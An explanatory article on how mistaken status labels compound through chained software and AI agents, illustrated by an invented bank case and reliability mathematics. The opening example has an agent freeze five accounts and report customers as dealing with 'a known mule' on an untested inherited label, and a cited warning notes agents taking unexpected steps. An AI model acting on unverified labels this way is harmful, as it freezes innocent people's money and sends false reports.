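# Compounding errors when AI agents chain status inferences about people and objects

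## What a chain of status inferences is

A *status inference* is a conclusion that a person or object belongs to a category that permits certain treatment. For example, a bank may conclude that a customer is a fraudster and close the account, or an army may conclude that a building is a military site and treat it as a lawful target. Organisations now leave part of this work to software, and they often connect several programs so that each starts from the previous one's conclusion. Some of these chains include AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with some independence. When an early conclusion is wrong, later steps can extend the mistake to people the first step did not cover, and can act on it before anyone reviews it.

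### One account, followed through the chain

In this invented example, four friends share a flat, and one of them, Ana, collects the rent. On the first of each month, three transfers arrive in her account, and within the hour she sends the whole sum to the landlord. Money launderers use accounts in much the same way. A *money mule* is a person who receives the proceeds of crime in their account and passes them on, sometimes for a cut and sometimes without understanding what is happening.

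Ana's bank runs a model that estimates how likely each account is to be a mule account. Money that comes in and goes straight out raises the estimate, and Ana's account gets 0.71. This number is a *score*, which expresses how likely a status is. A cut-off then turns the score into a yes or a no. The bank's cut-off is 0.65, so a program writes "mule" in Ana's customer record. That word is a *label*, the recorded result that later steps receive from a status inference.

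Overnight, a second program looks for accounts connected to labelled ones. The three flatmates share Ana's address, and the landlord has received money from her, so the program marks all four accounts "linked to mule". It does not recalculate Ana's score or examine the rent payments. A *handoff* is the point where one step's output becomes another step's input, and an *inherited label* is a label that the later step uses without testing. Here, the scoring model is *upstream* and the linking program is *downstream*.

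In the morning an agent with access to the bank's systems opens the five cases. It freezes the accounts and reports to the authorities that four customers exchanged funds with "a known mule". Every component has worked as designed, but a score of 0.71 has become "known", five people cannot pay for anything, and the landlord's mortgage payment bounces.

Parts of this chain exist. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC in which a model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and a cut-off of 0.8 determines which become alerts. A language model then writes an explanation of each alert for the analysts, who can investigate about 100 cases a week. Unlike in Ana's case, trained analysts make the final decision.

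The linking step has already done harm on a large scale without AI agents. In September 2025, Thai police and banks widened their tracking of money that had passed through mule accounts and froze accounts further along the trail, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reported that shop owners and street vendors who had taken ordinary payments were locked out of their accounts. The wide reach was deliberate. A central bank official explained that victims take about 20 hours on average to notice and report a scam, by which time the money has moved on. The banks then changed how they treated affected accounts, as well as the speed of appeals. Under the new guidelines, they would suspend only the sum linked to fraud and leave the rest of the account usable, according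 to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025).

### How often the label is wrong

Ana is a *false positive*, a case that has the label but not the status. The number of false positives depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the status. *Precision* is the share of labelled cases that have the status.

*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) reports a test of a model on 14,110 Indian retail bank accounts, of which 373 belonged to confirmed mules, a base rate of 2.6%. The model flagged 405 accounts, 337 of them correctly. The other 68 were only about 0.5% of the 13,737 accounts that did not belong to mules. But a downstream program receives only the 405 flagged accounts, and about one in six of those labels is wrong (the precision is 83.2%). Mules can be even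 rarer than in this dataset. Ahmad and Deodhar mention earlier work at a Norwegian bank where they made up well under 1% of cases.

These definitions depend on what is "truly" the case, but the Indian and OCBC figures both check one status inference against another. The Indian data count every account as innocent unless investigators confirmed it as a mule. Some of the 68 false positives may therefore be mules whom nobody investigated, and the accounts the model cleared may also include undetected mules. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that the investigations limit their precision figures. OCBC's headline figure has a similar limit. Analysts there confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, but each alert came with the system's own written case for suspicion.

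### Why a status is different from a measurement

Ana's balance of 1,900 euros is a measurement. It can be wrong, and the error can be passed on, but the balance alone doesn't oblige anyone to do anything to her, whereas the status "mule" does. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, Thai rules require digital asset businesses to treat the owners of "black, dark grey, or light grey" mule accounts as high-risk customers. The businesses must also refuse, freeze or close accounts associated with people whom a government operations centre has flagged. A cryptocurrency exchange can meet these duties without having seen any suspicious transfers.

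Whether Ana is a mule also depends on how the term is defined. In Britain, firms share confirmed cases through the National Fraud Database, which is run by the non-profit Cifas. To file a customer as a mule, a firm needs evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. A willing accomplice and someone who answered a fake job advertisement can make identical transfers, but only the accomplice meets this standard. The transfers alone do not establish what the customer knew, which is why, as a Financial Ombudsman Service decision notes, Cifas requires its members to speak to the customer.

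Firms apply the definition unevenly. In *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025), the FCA, the British regulator, counted 194,084 customers whom 25 firms had removed as mules between January 2022 and September 2023. The firms had reported only 37% of them to the database. One firm reported 6% of its mules, while others reported more than 66%. The demanding standard of proof explains part of the gap, but some firms also had blanket policies, such as leaving out certain age groups or people who received the money second- or third-hand. The regulator thought the evidence was good enough to file in nearly a third of the unreported cases it sampled. Filings fell by 17% in the first half of 2025. Analysts cited by Payments Industry Intelligence attributed the fall to guidance on treating vulnerable customers more carefully, and saw no drop in muling itself. A model trained on these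 labels learns firms' reporting practices as well as customers' behaviour.

Objects have statuses too. A building's length is a measurement, but "military site" is a status that, under the law of armed conflict, depends largely on how people use the building. A barracks can close and reopen as a clinic in the same building. If a target database still lists it as a barracks, that entry is a *stale label*, a record that was right when an analyst made it but wasn't updated when the status changed. Customers' statuses also change, in both directions. The FCA found that only one of the firms it reviewed checked existing customers against the fraud database in real time. Most of the others missed new fraud markers that other firms had added, in one case for more than two years, so their outdated records still showed those customers as clean.

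Both kinds of staleness arise because organisations store statuses and reuse them. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* states that the database can hold a person's information for up to six years, and that a member who finds a record must investigate further and must not simply reject the application. The British system therefore has an explicit rule against inherited labels, but the rule is hard to follow. In one complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a woman whom the bank Halifax had marked said that other lenders were declining her applications. The ombudsman found that Halifax had treated her fairly and was not responsible for other lenders' decisions, since they should make their own enquiries. She would have to take up any disagreement with those lenders. To make a proper enquiry, a lender needs the label's *provenance*, the record of what evidence and which earlier labels it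 rests on, and the word "mule" does not include that record.

### What a cut-off throws away

Suppose a bank sets its cut-off at 0.5. The model labels both an account with a score of 0.51 and an account with a score of 0.99 "mule". If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 51 of every 100 accounts scored at 0.51 are mule accounts, then the first label is wrong nearly half the time and the second about once in a hundred. A downstream program that receives only the label can't tell the two accounts apart. The model labels an account at 0.49 "clear", on almost the same evidence as the one at 0.51.

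Passing on the number would help, provided its meaning was passed on too. Ahmad and Deodhar compared five models on the same accounts and used the same procedure to choose a cut-off for each. The cut-off was 0.640 for their own model, 0.905 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and 0.980 for a second model that works on networks of linked records. A score of 0.90 is therefore high enough to flag an account if it comes from their model, but not if it comes from either of the other two.

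Cut-offs also depend on factors unrelated to the customer, such as staffing. At OCBC, roughly one in five true mules scores below 0.8 and so escapes immediate attention. Zhang and colleagues explain that a lower cut-off would catch more of them but produce more alerts than the analysts could handle. If the bank hired more analysts and lowered the cut-off, some customers would get a label without having done anything new.

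A bank still needs a cut-off to decide whether to freeze an account or leave it open. The information lost by turning a score into a label matters most when this happens early and several later steps build on the result. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) proposes using two cut-offs, which can reduce this loss. Accounts below the lower cut-off count as innocent, accounts above the higher one count as fraudulent, and those in between get neither label.

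### Where the idea comes from

Engineers first met this problem in language processing, where programs have long worked in sequence. One program labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and a second uses those labels to work out the structure of the sentence. If the first labels "duck" as a noun in "they saw her duck", the second will treat the sentence as being about a bird, even if it means that they saw her lower her head.

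"Cascade" was at first a favourable name for the design. *Cascaded Grammatical Relation Assignment* (1999) found that adding even imperfect modules improved the overall result. The design's drawback became known as "cascading errors", notably through a 2006 paper by Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng that used the phrase in its title and offered a Bayesian remedy. *Syntactic Scaffolds for Semantic Structures* (2018) still judged that such remedies took too much computing time to be practical. Errors can cause later errors even within a single program that makes its decisions one after another. *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning* (Lê and Fokkens, 2017) traced 27% of one sentence-analysing program's errors to its own earlier errors.

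In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, extended the concern to commercial software. The paper is mainly about the cost of maintaining such software, but two of its terms fit Ana's bank well. One is the *correction cascade*, which arises when engineers need a model for a slightly different problem and train it to adjust the output of an existing one. Suppose the card department builds a card-fraud model on top of the mule score. The card model adapts to the mule model's quirks, so a later improvement to the mule model can make the card model worse. With enough layers, engineers can't improve any single model without making the whole system worse.

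An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the people who run the model knowing. A loan team's script might read the "mule" field because it happened to be in a shared table. If the bank later clears Ana, the fraud team will correct its own record but have no reason to tell the loan team. Sculley and colleagues also objected to passing on predictions as plain numbers. They wanted each prediction to come with information about the model that produced it and how to use it, which the 0.90 above lacks.

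### What agents add

Older pipelines usually pass a number or a fixed category from one step to the next, while language models pass sentences. A sentence can preserve doubt that a yes-or-no field would lose ("probably a mule, though the pattern also fits shared rent"), but it can also drop the doubt or add facts. OCBC instructs its language model to cite only the ten factors that moved the score most and not to speculate. One of the most common faults in the three models the bank tested was exaggerating how much a factor had contributed, occasionally tenfold. The models also misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out, the pattern that put Ana under suspicion. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 20 alerts, all about confirmed mules, so the results don't show how convincing a case the models would write against an innocent customer.

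The second addition is memory, though conventional systems already store labels and feed them back in. OCBC's model factors in how many of a customer's connections have been the subject of suspicious transaction reports, so a report on Ana's flatmates could count against the people they deal with. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can also do this, but less visibly. If it has written "Ana, known mule" in its notes, it may retrieve the line months later when a flatmate applies for a loan. A bank that wants to withdraw a label can search for it in a database column, but a paraphrase in an agent's notes is much harder to find.

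Agents can also act. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal may take an unexpected step that is hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound as it keeps working inside a bank's systems. In Ana's case, the freeze causes new oddities, such as returned payments and missed bills, which a monitoring model may then count as further signs of trouble.

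How far banks have gone in this direction is uncertain. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026), FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time it takes to research fraud and money-laundering alerts. Helping with an investigation falls well short of freezing accounts unaided. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, says in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) that many institutions already use AI in monitoring and investigation, and it holds boards and senior management responsible for the results. It also reports that more than half of financial institutions use AI in their risk functions, but fewer than a third have a fully integrated framework for governing the models.

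## How error rates combine along a chain

A chain of status inferences can be more accurate than any of its steps, or far less accurate, depending on how the organisation connects the steps. A *filter* keeps a label only if every test flags the case. *Spread* copies a label from one case to others linked to it, as Ana's bank did with her flatmates. *Inheritance* uses one conclusion as a premise for the next, as the agent did when it reported dealings with "a known mule". Error rates combine differently in each type, though real chains often mix them.

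### Filters

If a bank has one million accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a test that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones will flag 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. Its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or 8.3%. More than nine in ten flags are wrong because innocent accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one.

Now the bank adds a second test of the same quality and keeps the label only if both tests flag the account. If the two tests err independently, their rates multiply:

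share of fraudulent accounts labelled = s₁ × s₂

share of innocent accounts labelled = f₁ × f₂

Here s is the share of fraudulent accounts that a test catches, and f is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags. The bank's combined rates are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 810 fraudulent accounts and about 100 innocent ones keep the label. Precision rises to 89%, but the bank now misses 190 fraudulent accounts instead of 100, and a third test would raise that to 271.

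Doctors use filters for the same reason. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual order, which is best known from HIV testing. The first test misses very few infected people, and the second rarely flags healthy ones. Only people who test positive on the first test need the second, so the second can be slower and more expensive.

If the bank instead labels an account when *either* test flags it, misses fall to 10 but 19,880 innocent accounts get the label. An organisation can adopt this rule unintentionally, for instance when several departments can each write "fraud" in a shared record.

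The 89% precision holds only if the tests' false alarms are independent, meaning that an innocent account flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent account to be flagged by the second. Two tests that both respond to money leaving an account soon after it arrives will tend to flag the same rent collectors. If the second test repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, 5,994 innocent accounts keep the label and precision falls to about 12%.

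| Rule for labelling an account | Fraudulent accounts labelled | Innocent accounts labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Either of two independent tests flags it | 990 | 19,880 | 4.7% |
| Both of two independent tests flag it | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Both flag it, and the second repeats 60% of false alarms | 810 | 5,994 | 12% |

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the formula for tests that are not independent. It adds a covariance term, c, which measures how far the errors coincide, so the share of innocent cases labelled becomes f₁ × f₂ + c. In the bank's case, f₁ × f₂ is 0.0001 and c is 0.0059, which is 59 times as large. Even if the second test repeated only 8% of the first one's false alarms, precision would fall to about 50%.

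*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains one benefit of overlap. A positively dependent second test also confirms more of the true cases that the first one caught, so the filter misses fewer. This barely helps the bank, because even if the second test confirmed all 900 fraudulent accounts along with the 5,994 innocent ones, precision would still be only 13%.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* says that assuming the tests are independent is simplest, but that positive correlation is more plausible. It recommends calculating the result for low, moderate and high correlations if nobody has measured the actual value. A bank that has measured each test separately, but not the correlation between them, can't tell whether its precision is nearer 89% or 12%.

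### Counting the same evidence twice

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any test, the odds that an account is fraudulent are 1 to 999. A test result multiplies these odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of that result if the account is fraudulent divided by the chance if it is innocent. For a positive result from the bank's test, this is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.

after one positive result: 1/999 × 90 = 0.09, a probability of 8.3%

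after a second, independent positive result: 1/999 × 90 × 90 = 8.1, a probability of 89%

Suppose there is no second test. The first program writes "suspected fraud" in the customer's record. An agent downstream reads that label, then reads the transfers that produced it, and counts them as two findings. It multiplies the odds by 90 twice and reports a probability of 89%. The correct probability is still 8.3%, because the agent has learned nothing new. If a third system counts the agent's report as further evidence, the figure becomes 99.9%.

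An exact copy of a test has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it repeats the first positive whether or not the account is fraudulent. Tests that partly overlap have a ratio between 1 and the 90 of an independent test. If the second test repeats 60% of the first test's false alarms, its likelihood ratio after a first positive is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which gives the 12% from before.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a general formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two sources. In that case k sources are worth

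k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5, and no number of extra sources can raise the total above 1.7.

A common remedy is to tell a language model to count each source once. Shao and his co-authors tested this by giving models six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers controlled how much reports from the same source shared errors, so they could calculate the exact answer and compare the models' answers with it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but when the reports erred independently, this made their answers worse because they discarded real evidence. Without the instruction, their answers had been very close to the exact one. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when reports erred independently, but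 it did better when the reports were copies.

The prompts in this experiment stated how the reports depended on one another. A bank's agent would need to know where each label came from to work that out, and it might not use that information even if it had it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several reports of a single trial. Adding more agents can create the same problem. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

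### Spread

Filters and double counting concern one account at a time. Spread multiplies the number of accounts affected. If a labelled account has m links, and each linked account inherits the label with probability q, the expected number of further labels is

m × q

With 40 links and a probability of 0.25, one label produces 10 more. If those accounts pass the label on at the same rate, and their links don't overlap, the next round adds 100 and the one after that 1,000. The label keeps spreading until it runs out of new accounts if m × q is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. At q = 0.02, 40 links give 0.8 further labels per account, so one label leads to at most four others on average, however many rounds the program runs.

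Spreading labels from one account to others can undo the precision gained by filtering. Suppose the label on each of the 10,890 accounts flagged by the bank's single test is copied to ten unflagged accounts, without overlaps. That adds 108,900 labels, but only 100 fraudulent accounts remain unflagged. At least 108,800 of the new labels are therefore wrong, and precision falls from 8.3% to 0.8% at best.

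If the bank runs both independent tests first, 910 accounts pass on their labels and precision drops from 89% to at most 10%. If it instead runs the second test after the spread, on each labelled account's own transactions, up to 900 fraudulent and about 1,190 innocent accounts keep the label, and precision is up to 43%. A bank therefore gets more from a test placed after the linking step, although real links overlap, which reduces the number of wrong labels.

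The average of ten also hides how unevenly the harm falls. Wrongly labelling a pensioner with four links leads to one further label, while wrongly labelling a landlord with 400 tenants leads to 100, all based on the same error.

### Inheritance

Suppose an investigation agent concludes that an account belongs to a mule, that a certain network recruited the mule, that a phone number in the file belongs to the recruiter, that the recruiter is a particular man, and that he lives at a particular address. The address is useful only if all five conclusions hold. The chance of that is

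p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step is right, given that the earlier ones were. If every step is 95% reliable, the chance that all hold is 0.95⁵ = 0.77 after five steps and 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 after ten.

These numbers have to be precisions. The bank's fraud test catches 90% of fraudulent accounts and clears 99% of legitimate ones, but only 8.3% of the accounts it flags are fraudulent. Because the next step receives only flagged accounts, the number to use for the test is 8.3%, not 90% or 99%. A chain that starts from that label and adds four steps at 95% has a 6.7% chance of being right at every step. Perfecting the four later steps would raise this only to 8.3%.

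### Is success always the per-step rate to the power of n?

When all n steps have the same reliability p, the product is pⁿ. People often use this formula to explain why AI agents fail at long tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), for example, argues that even a small error rate per step compounds until agents that are reliable on short tasks fail almost systematically on long ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule assumes each step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects an error. The paper also concludes from the rule that small gains in reliability per step can allow much longer tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the whole chain succeeds falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore drops below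 even odds at 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable does so at 693.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) tested a version of the rule on data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR had recorded agents' success on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and how long humans needed for each. Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour ones.

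A constant risk of failure fit the data only roughly. It implies that the task length an agent can complete 80% of the time is about a third of the length it can complete half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, it was about a quarter (15 minutes against 59). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that, across models, the 50% length was four to six times the 80% length.

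In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord revised his earlier view after a reanalysis of METR's data convinced him that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. He also warned that two curves with a similar fit gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20 for how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. Reliability in that range matters to a bank deciding whether an agent may freeze accounts unaided.

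But the risk may appear to fall only because the average combines tasks with different risks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half 1%. In the first minute the average risk is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among those still going is about 1.5%, even though no single task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind are consistent with even a risk that *rises* during each task.

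In another experiment relevant to the power rule, Zhao had the model Qwen3-8B work through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous answer. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task was 24 steps long, but in only 573 of 800 when it was 48 steps long. A second model showed an even larger drop at greater lengths. The first 24 steps were the same in both tasks, so their success rate was not fixed and could not simply be measured on a short task and raised to a power. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

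Accuracy also falls when a model receives several separate problems at once. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found that the model reasons less about each problem and loses the most accuracy on those that need long reasoning. An agent reviewing 40 linked accounts together may therefore judge each one less accurately than if it reviewed them one at a time.

#### When the rule is too hopeful

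The rule underestimates failure if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and his co-authors asked models to keep a running sum and gave them all the numbers and instructions they needed. They then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This affected larger models too, but not "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Such reasoning may not fully protect models in more realistic settings, since *The Cost of Failure* (2026) links failed tool calls in an agent's history to lower success even for advanced commercial models.

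Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for the same pattern in about 7,000 runs by 22 models. After calling a tool that most successful runs didn't use, an agent was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so again on its next call. Lee's main result is that runs that strayed from the path successful runs usually took tended to fail more often. This result comes from comparing runs of the same model on the same task, so weak models or difficult tasks are unlikely to explain it.

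A curve can match the power rule even when the rule's assumption of constant per-step accuracy is false. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly small or older models on four kinds of task, and the power rule described the decline best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. But in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, well below the 33% the rule predicts. But the ten models in the study averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, above the rule's rough prediction of 34%. They averaged 52.1% on very long tasks, so the decline had stopped.

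#### When the rule is too gloomy

Some errors in a chain do not affect the result. The power rule caught on as an argument about *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. With a 1% error rate per token, only 37% of 100-token answers would be free of errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens in a long text matter much. If nine tokens in the hundred matter, the chance of getting all nine right at that error rate is 91%. Their argument relies on other people's findings, and nobody has measured all its quantities together, but it also applies to status inferences. A misspelt street name in a fraud file may change nothing, while a wrong digit in an account number puts the fraud label on a stranger.

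Agents also correct some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none, though easier tasks may explain part of that difference. Recovery also varies greatly between models. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps.

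Designers can add outside correction, such as a vote among several agents. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into more than a million steps, had several agents attempt each one, and took a vote. Without voting, an agent with a 1% error rate per step would have almost no chance of completing such a task under the power rule. But if three agents each err independently 1% of the time, a majority is wrong on only about 0.03% of steps, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 97%. This calculation also assumes independent errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer.

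*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the power rule with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. If q is 3% and b is 5%, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps when recovery is impossible, and about 60% do when r is 25%.

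For labels, q is the chance that a step introduces a wrong one, r is the chance that someone withdraws it, and b is the chance that someone first takes an irreversible action based on it. The chance that a wrong label is withdrawn in time is then r/(r + b), which is 83% with these numbers. If no step re-examines labels, r is zero, and every wrong label leads to irreversible action if the chain runs long enough.

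## Why later steps tend to confirm the first label

A wrong label does little harm if someone withdraws it before anyone acts on it. The last formula treated the chance of withdrawal at each step as a fixed number, r, but r depends on whether the next reviewer brings anything new. Suppose an analyst opens Ana's file, reads "mule" and agrees. She may have started from the label and adjusted too little, or looked only for transfers that fitted it. The payments she read may be the same ones that produced the score. She could also get into more trouble at work for clearing a real criminal than for freezing an innocent customer's account. If the reviewer is a second model, it may have been trained on the same past cases as the first.

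A *confirmation cascade* is a series of later steps that agree with a label because they rely on the label itself or the evidence behind it, so they add little or no new evidence. In the bank's records, it looks the same as several people reaching one conclusion independently.

### Following the first two verdicts

This can happen even if nobody is careless or biased. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones chose but not why. To apply the model to the bank, suppose an account is equally likely to be fraudulent or innocent, and each reviewer has a private clue that is right 70% of the time.

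The first reviewer follows her clue. The second reviewer can infer her clue from her verdict. If his own clue agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict, and if it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

The third reviewer sees two verdicts. If they differ, they cancel out and she is in the first reviewer's position. If they match, they favour their answer by about 3 to 1, while an opposing clue of her own counts only 2.3 to 1 the other way. She therefore repeats the verdict whatever her clue shows. The fourth reviewer knows this, learns nothing from her verdict, and repeats it too, as does everyone after him. This is an *informational cascade*, and its chances follow from the first two verdicts:

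both right: 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595

both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195

one of each: 0.21

If the two reviewers in a pair disagree, the process starts again with the next pair. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. After ten reviewers, the chance that no cascade has started is 0.04%, so adding more reviewers barely changes the 25% figure.

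Reviewers who judge separately and then vote do much better than reviewers who see earlier judgments, because each vote adds independent evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, states that if each member of such a group is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

| Number of reviewers | Last reviewer wrong, if each sees the earlier verdicts | Majority wrong, if nobody does |
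|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 26% | 22% |
| 11 | 25% | 8% |
| 21 | 25% | 3% |

Three reviewers working separately are more accurate than any number working in sequence. The exact percentages apply only when both answers are equally likely at the start and the clues are equally reliable. In fraud cases, the two answers are rarely equally likely.

Putting the most accurate reviewer first can make the group less accurate. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second does best to copy her, and so does everyone after that. The whole group is then wrong 29% of the time because every decision rests on the first reviewer's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate to decide first, though they doubt that this order would arise on its own.

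They also compare this with a group whose members can see each other's clues. In that group, a long enough run of contrary clues eventually changes the group's conclusion, even if individual members had set their own clues aside. A label, by contrast, gives later steps the earlier conclusion but not the clue behind it.

### One report that comes back as two

In a cascade, later reviewers ignore what they know. A related error occurs when a reviewer's own opinion comes back to her and she takes it for someone else's. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, give the example of a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner, swayed by that rating, also rates the place poorly. The first diner takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one. Engineers who work on sensor networks call this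 *data incest*. Two banks could make the same error if one reported Ana, the other restricted her account because of the report, and the first then treated the restriction as new evidence.

The earlier fraud test example showed how much counting the same evidence twice can inflate a probability. Engineers' standard guard against this is *covariance intersection*, a method developed for combining estimates of quantities such as position. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, describe vehicles that share estimates of where other vehicles and pedestrians are. These estimates pass between cars, ground stations and cloud services until nobody can tell which sensor contributed what.

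Each estimate comes with a variance, P, which measures its uncertainty. The usual rule for combining two independent estimates adds their precision:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), both estimates have a variance of 1, so this rule gives 0.5. If the second is merely the first one returning by another route, the true variance is still 1, and the car is twice as sure as it should be. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

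1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

If both variances are 1, the combined variance is 1 whatever the weight. The combined variance is never too low, however strongly the two sources are correlated, as long as neither source's own variance was too low. A similar rule would multiply the bank's odds by 90 only once for two positive reports of unknown origin.

This safety reduces accuracy when the sources really are independent. Given one estimate with a variance of 1 and another with a variance of 4, the method keeps the first and discards the second. It gains more from combining sources with different strengths, such as one sensor that is accurate from north to south and another that is accurate from east to west. Even then, Forsling and colleagues show a case in which the resulting variance is twice what it could have been if the errors were known to be unrelated.

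Better records reduce the need for such caution. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, each part of a system pass on what its new measurements changed, not its whole updated estimate. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's method can remove the repeated opinion exactly, but only for some patterns of communication and only if the network's operator knows who saw what.

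### Reviewers who have seen the answer

The two faults described so far would mislead even a perfectly logical reviewer. Real reviewers also let an earlier answer change how they read the evidence. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring* when the answer is a number.

In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match about five years earlier, in a real case. The researchers said that the pair came from a notorious FBI error, and asked the examiners to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Three now found no match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original decision. The sample was tiny, and few contexts are as strong as a famous mistake. In a second study that year, Dror and David Charlton used everyday context, such as a suspect's confession. Six examiners changed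 a total of six of their 48 earlier decisions, but two of those changes were on pairs with no added context, so suggestion does not explain all of the inconsistency.

The FBI error began with a computer search in 2004 for a print from the Madrid train bombings. The search returned 20 candidates, and an examiner picked out Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners confirmed the match, and a court-appointed expert later agreed. Spanish police then linked the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that examiners had worked backwards, "seeing" details in the blurred print after studying Mayfield's clear one.

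Dror and three co-authors later named two ways bias travels through an investigation. In a *bias cascade*, irrelevant information passes from one stage to another, for example because the person who collected evidence at the scene also examines it in the laboratory. In a *bias snowball*, each influenced result becomes a reason to believe the next, so the bias grows. Their 2017 article describes these effects but doesn't measure their size.

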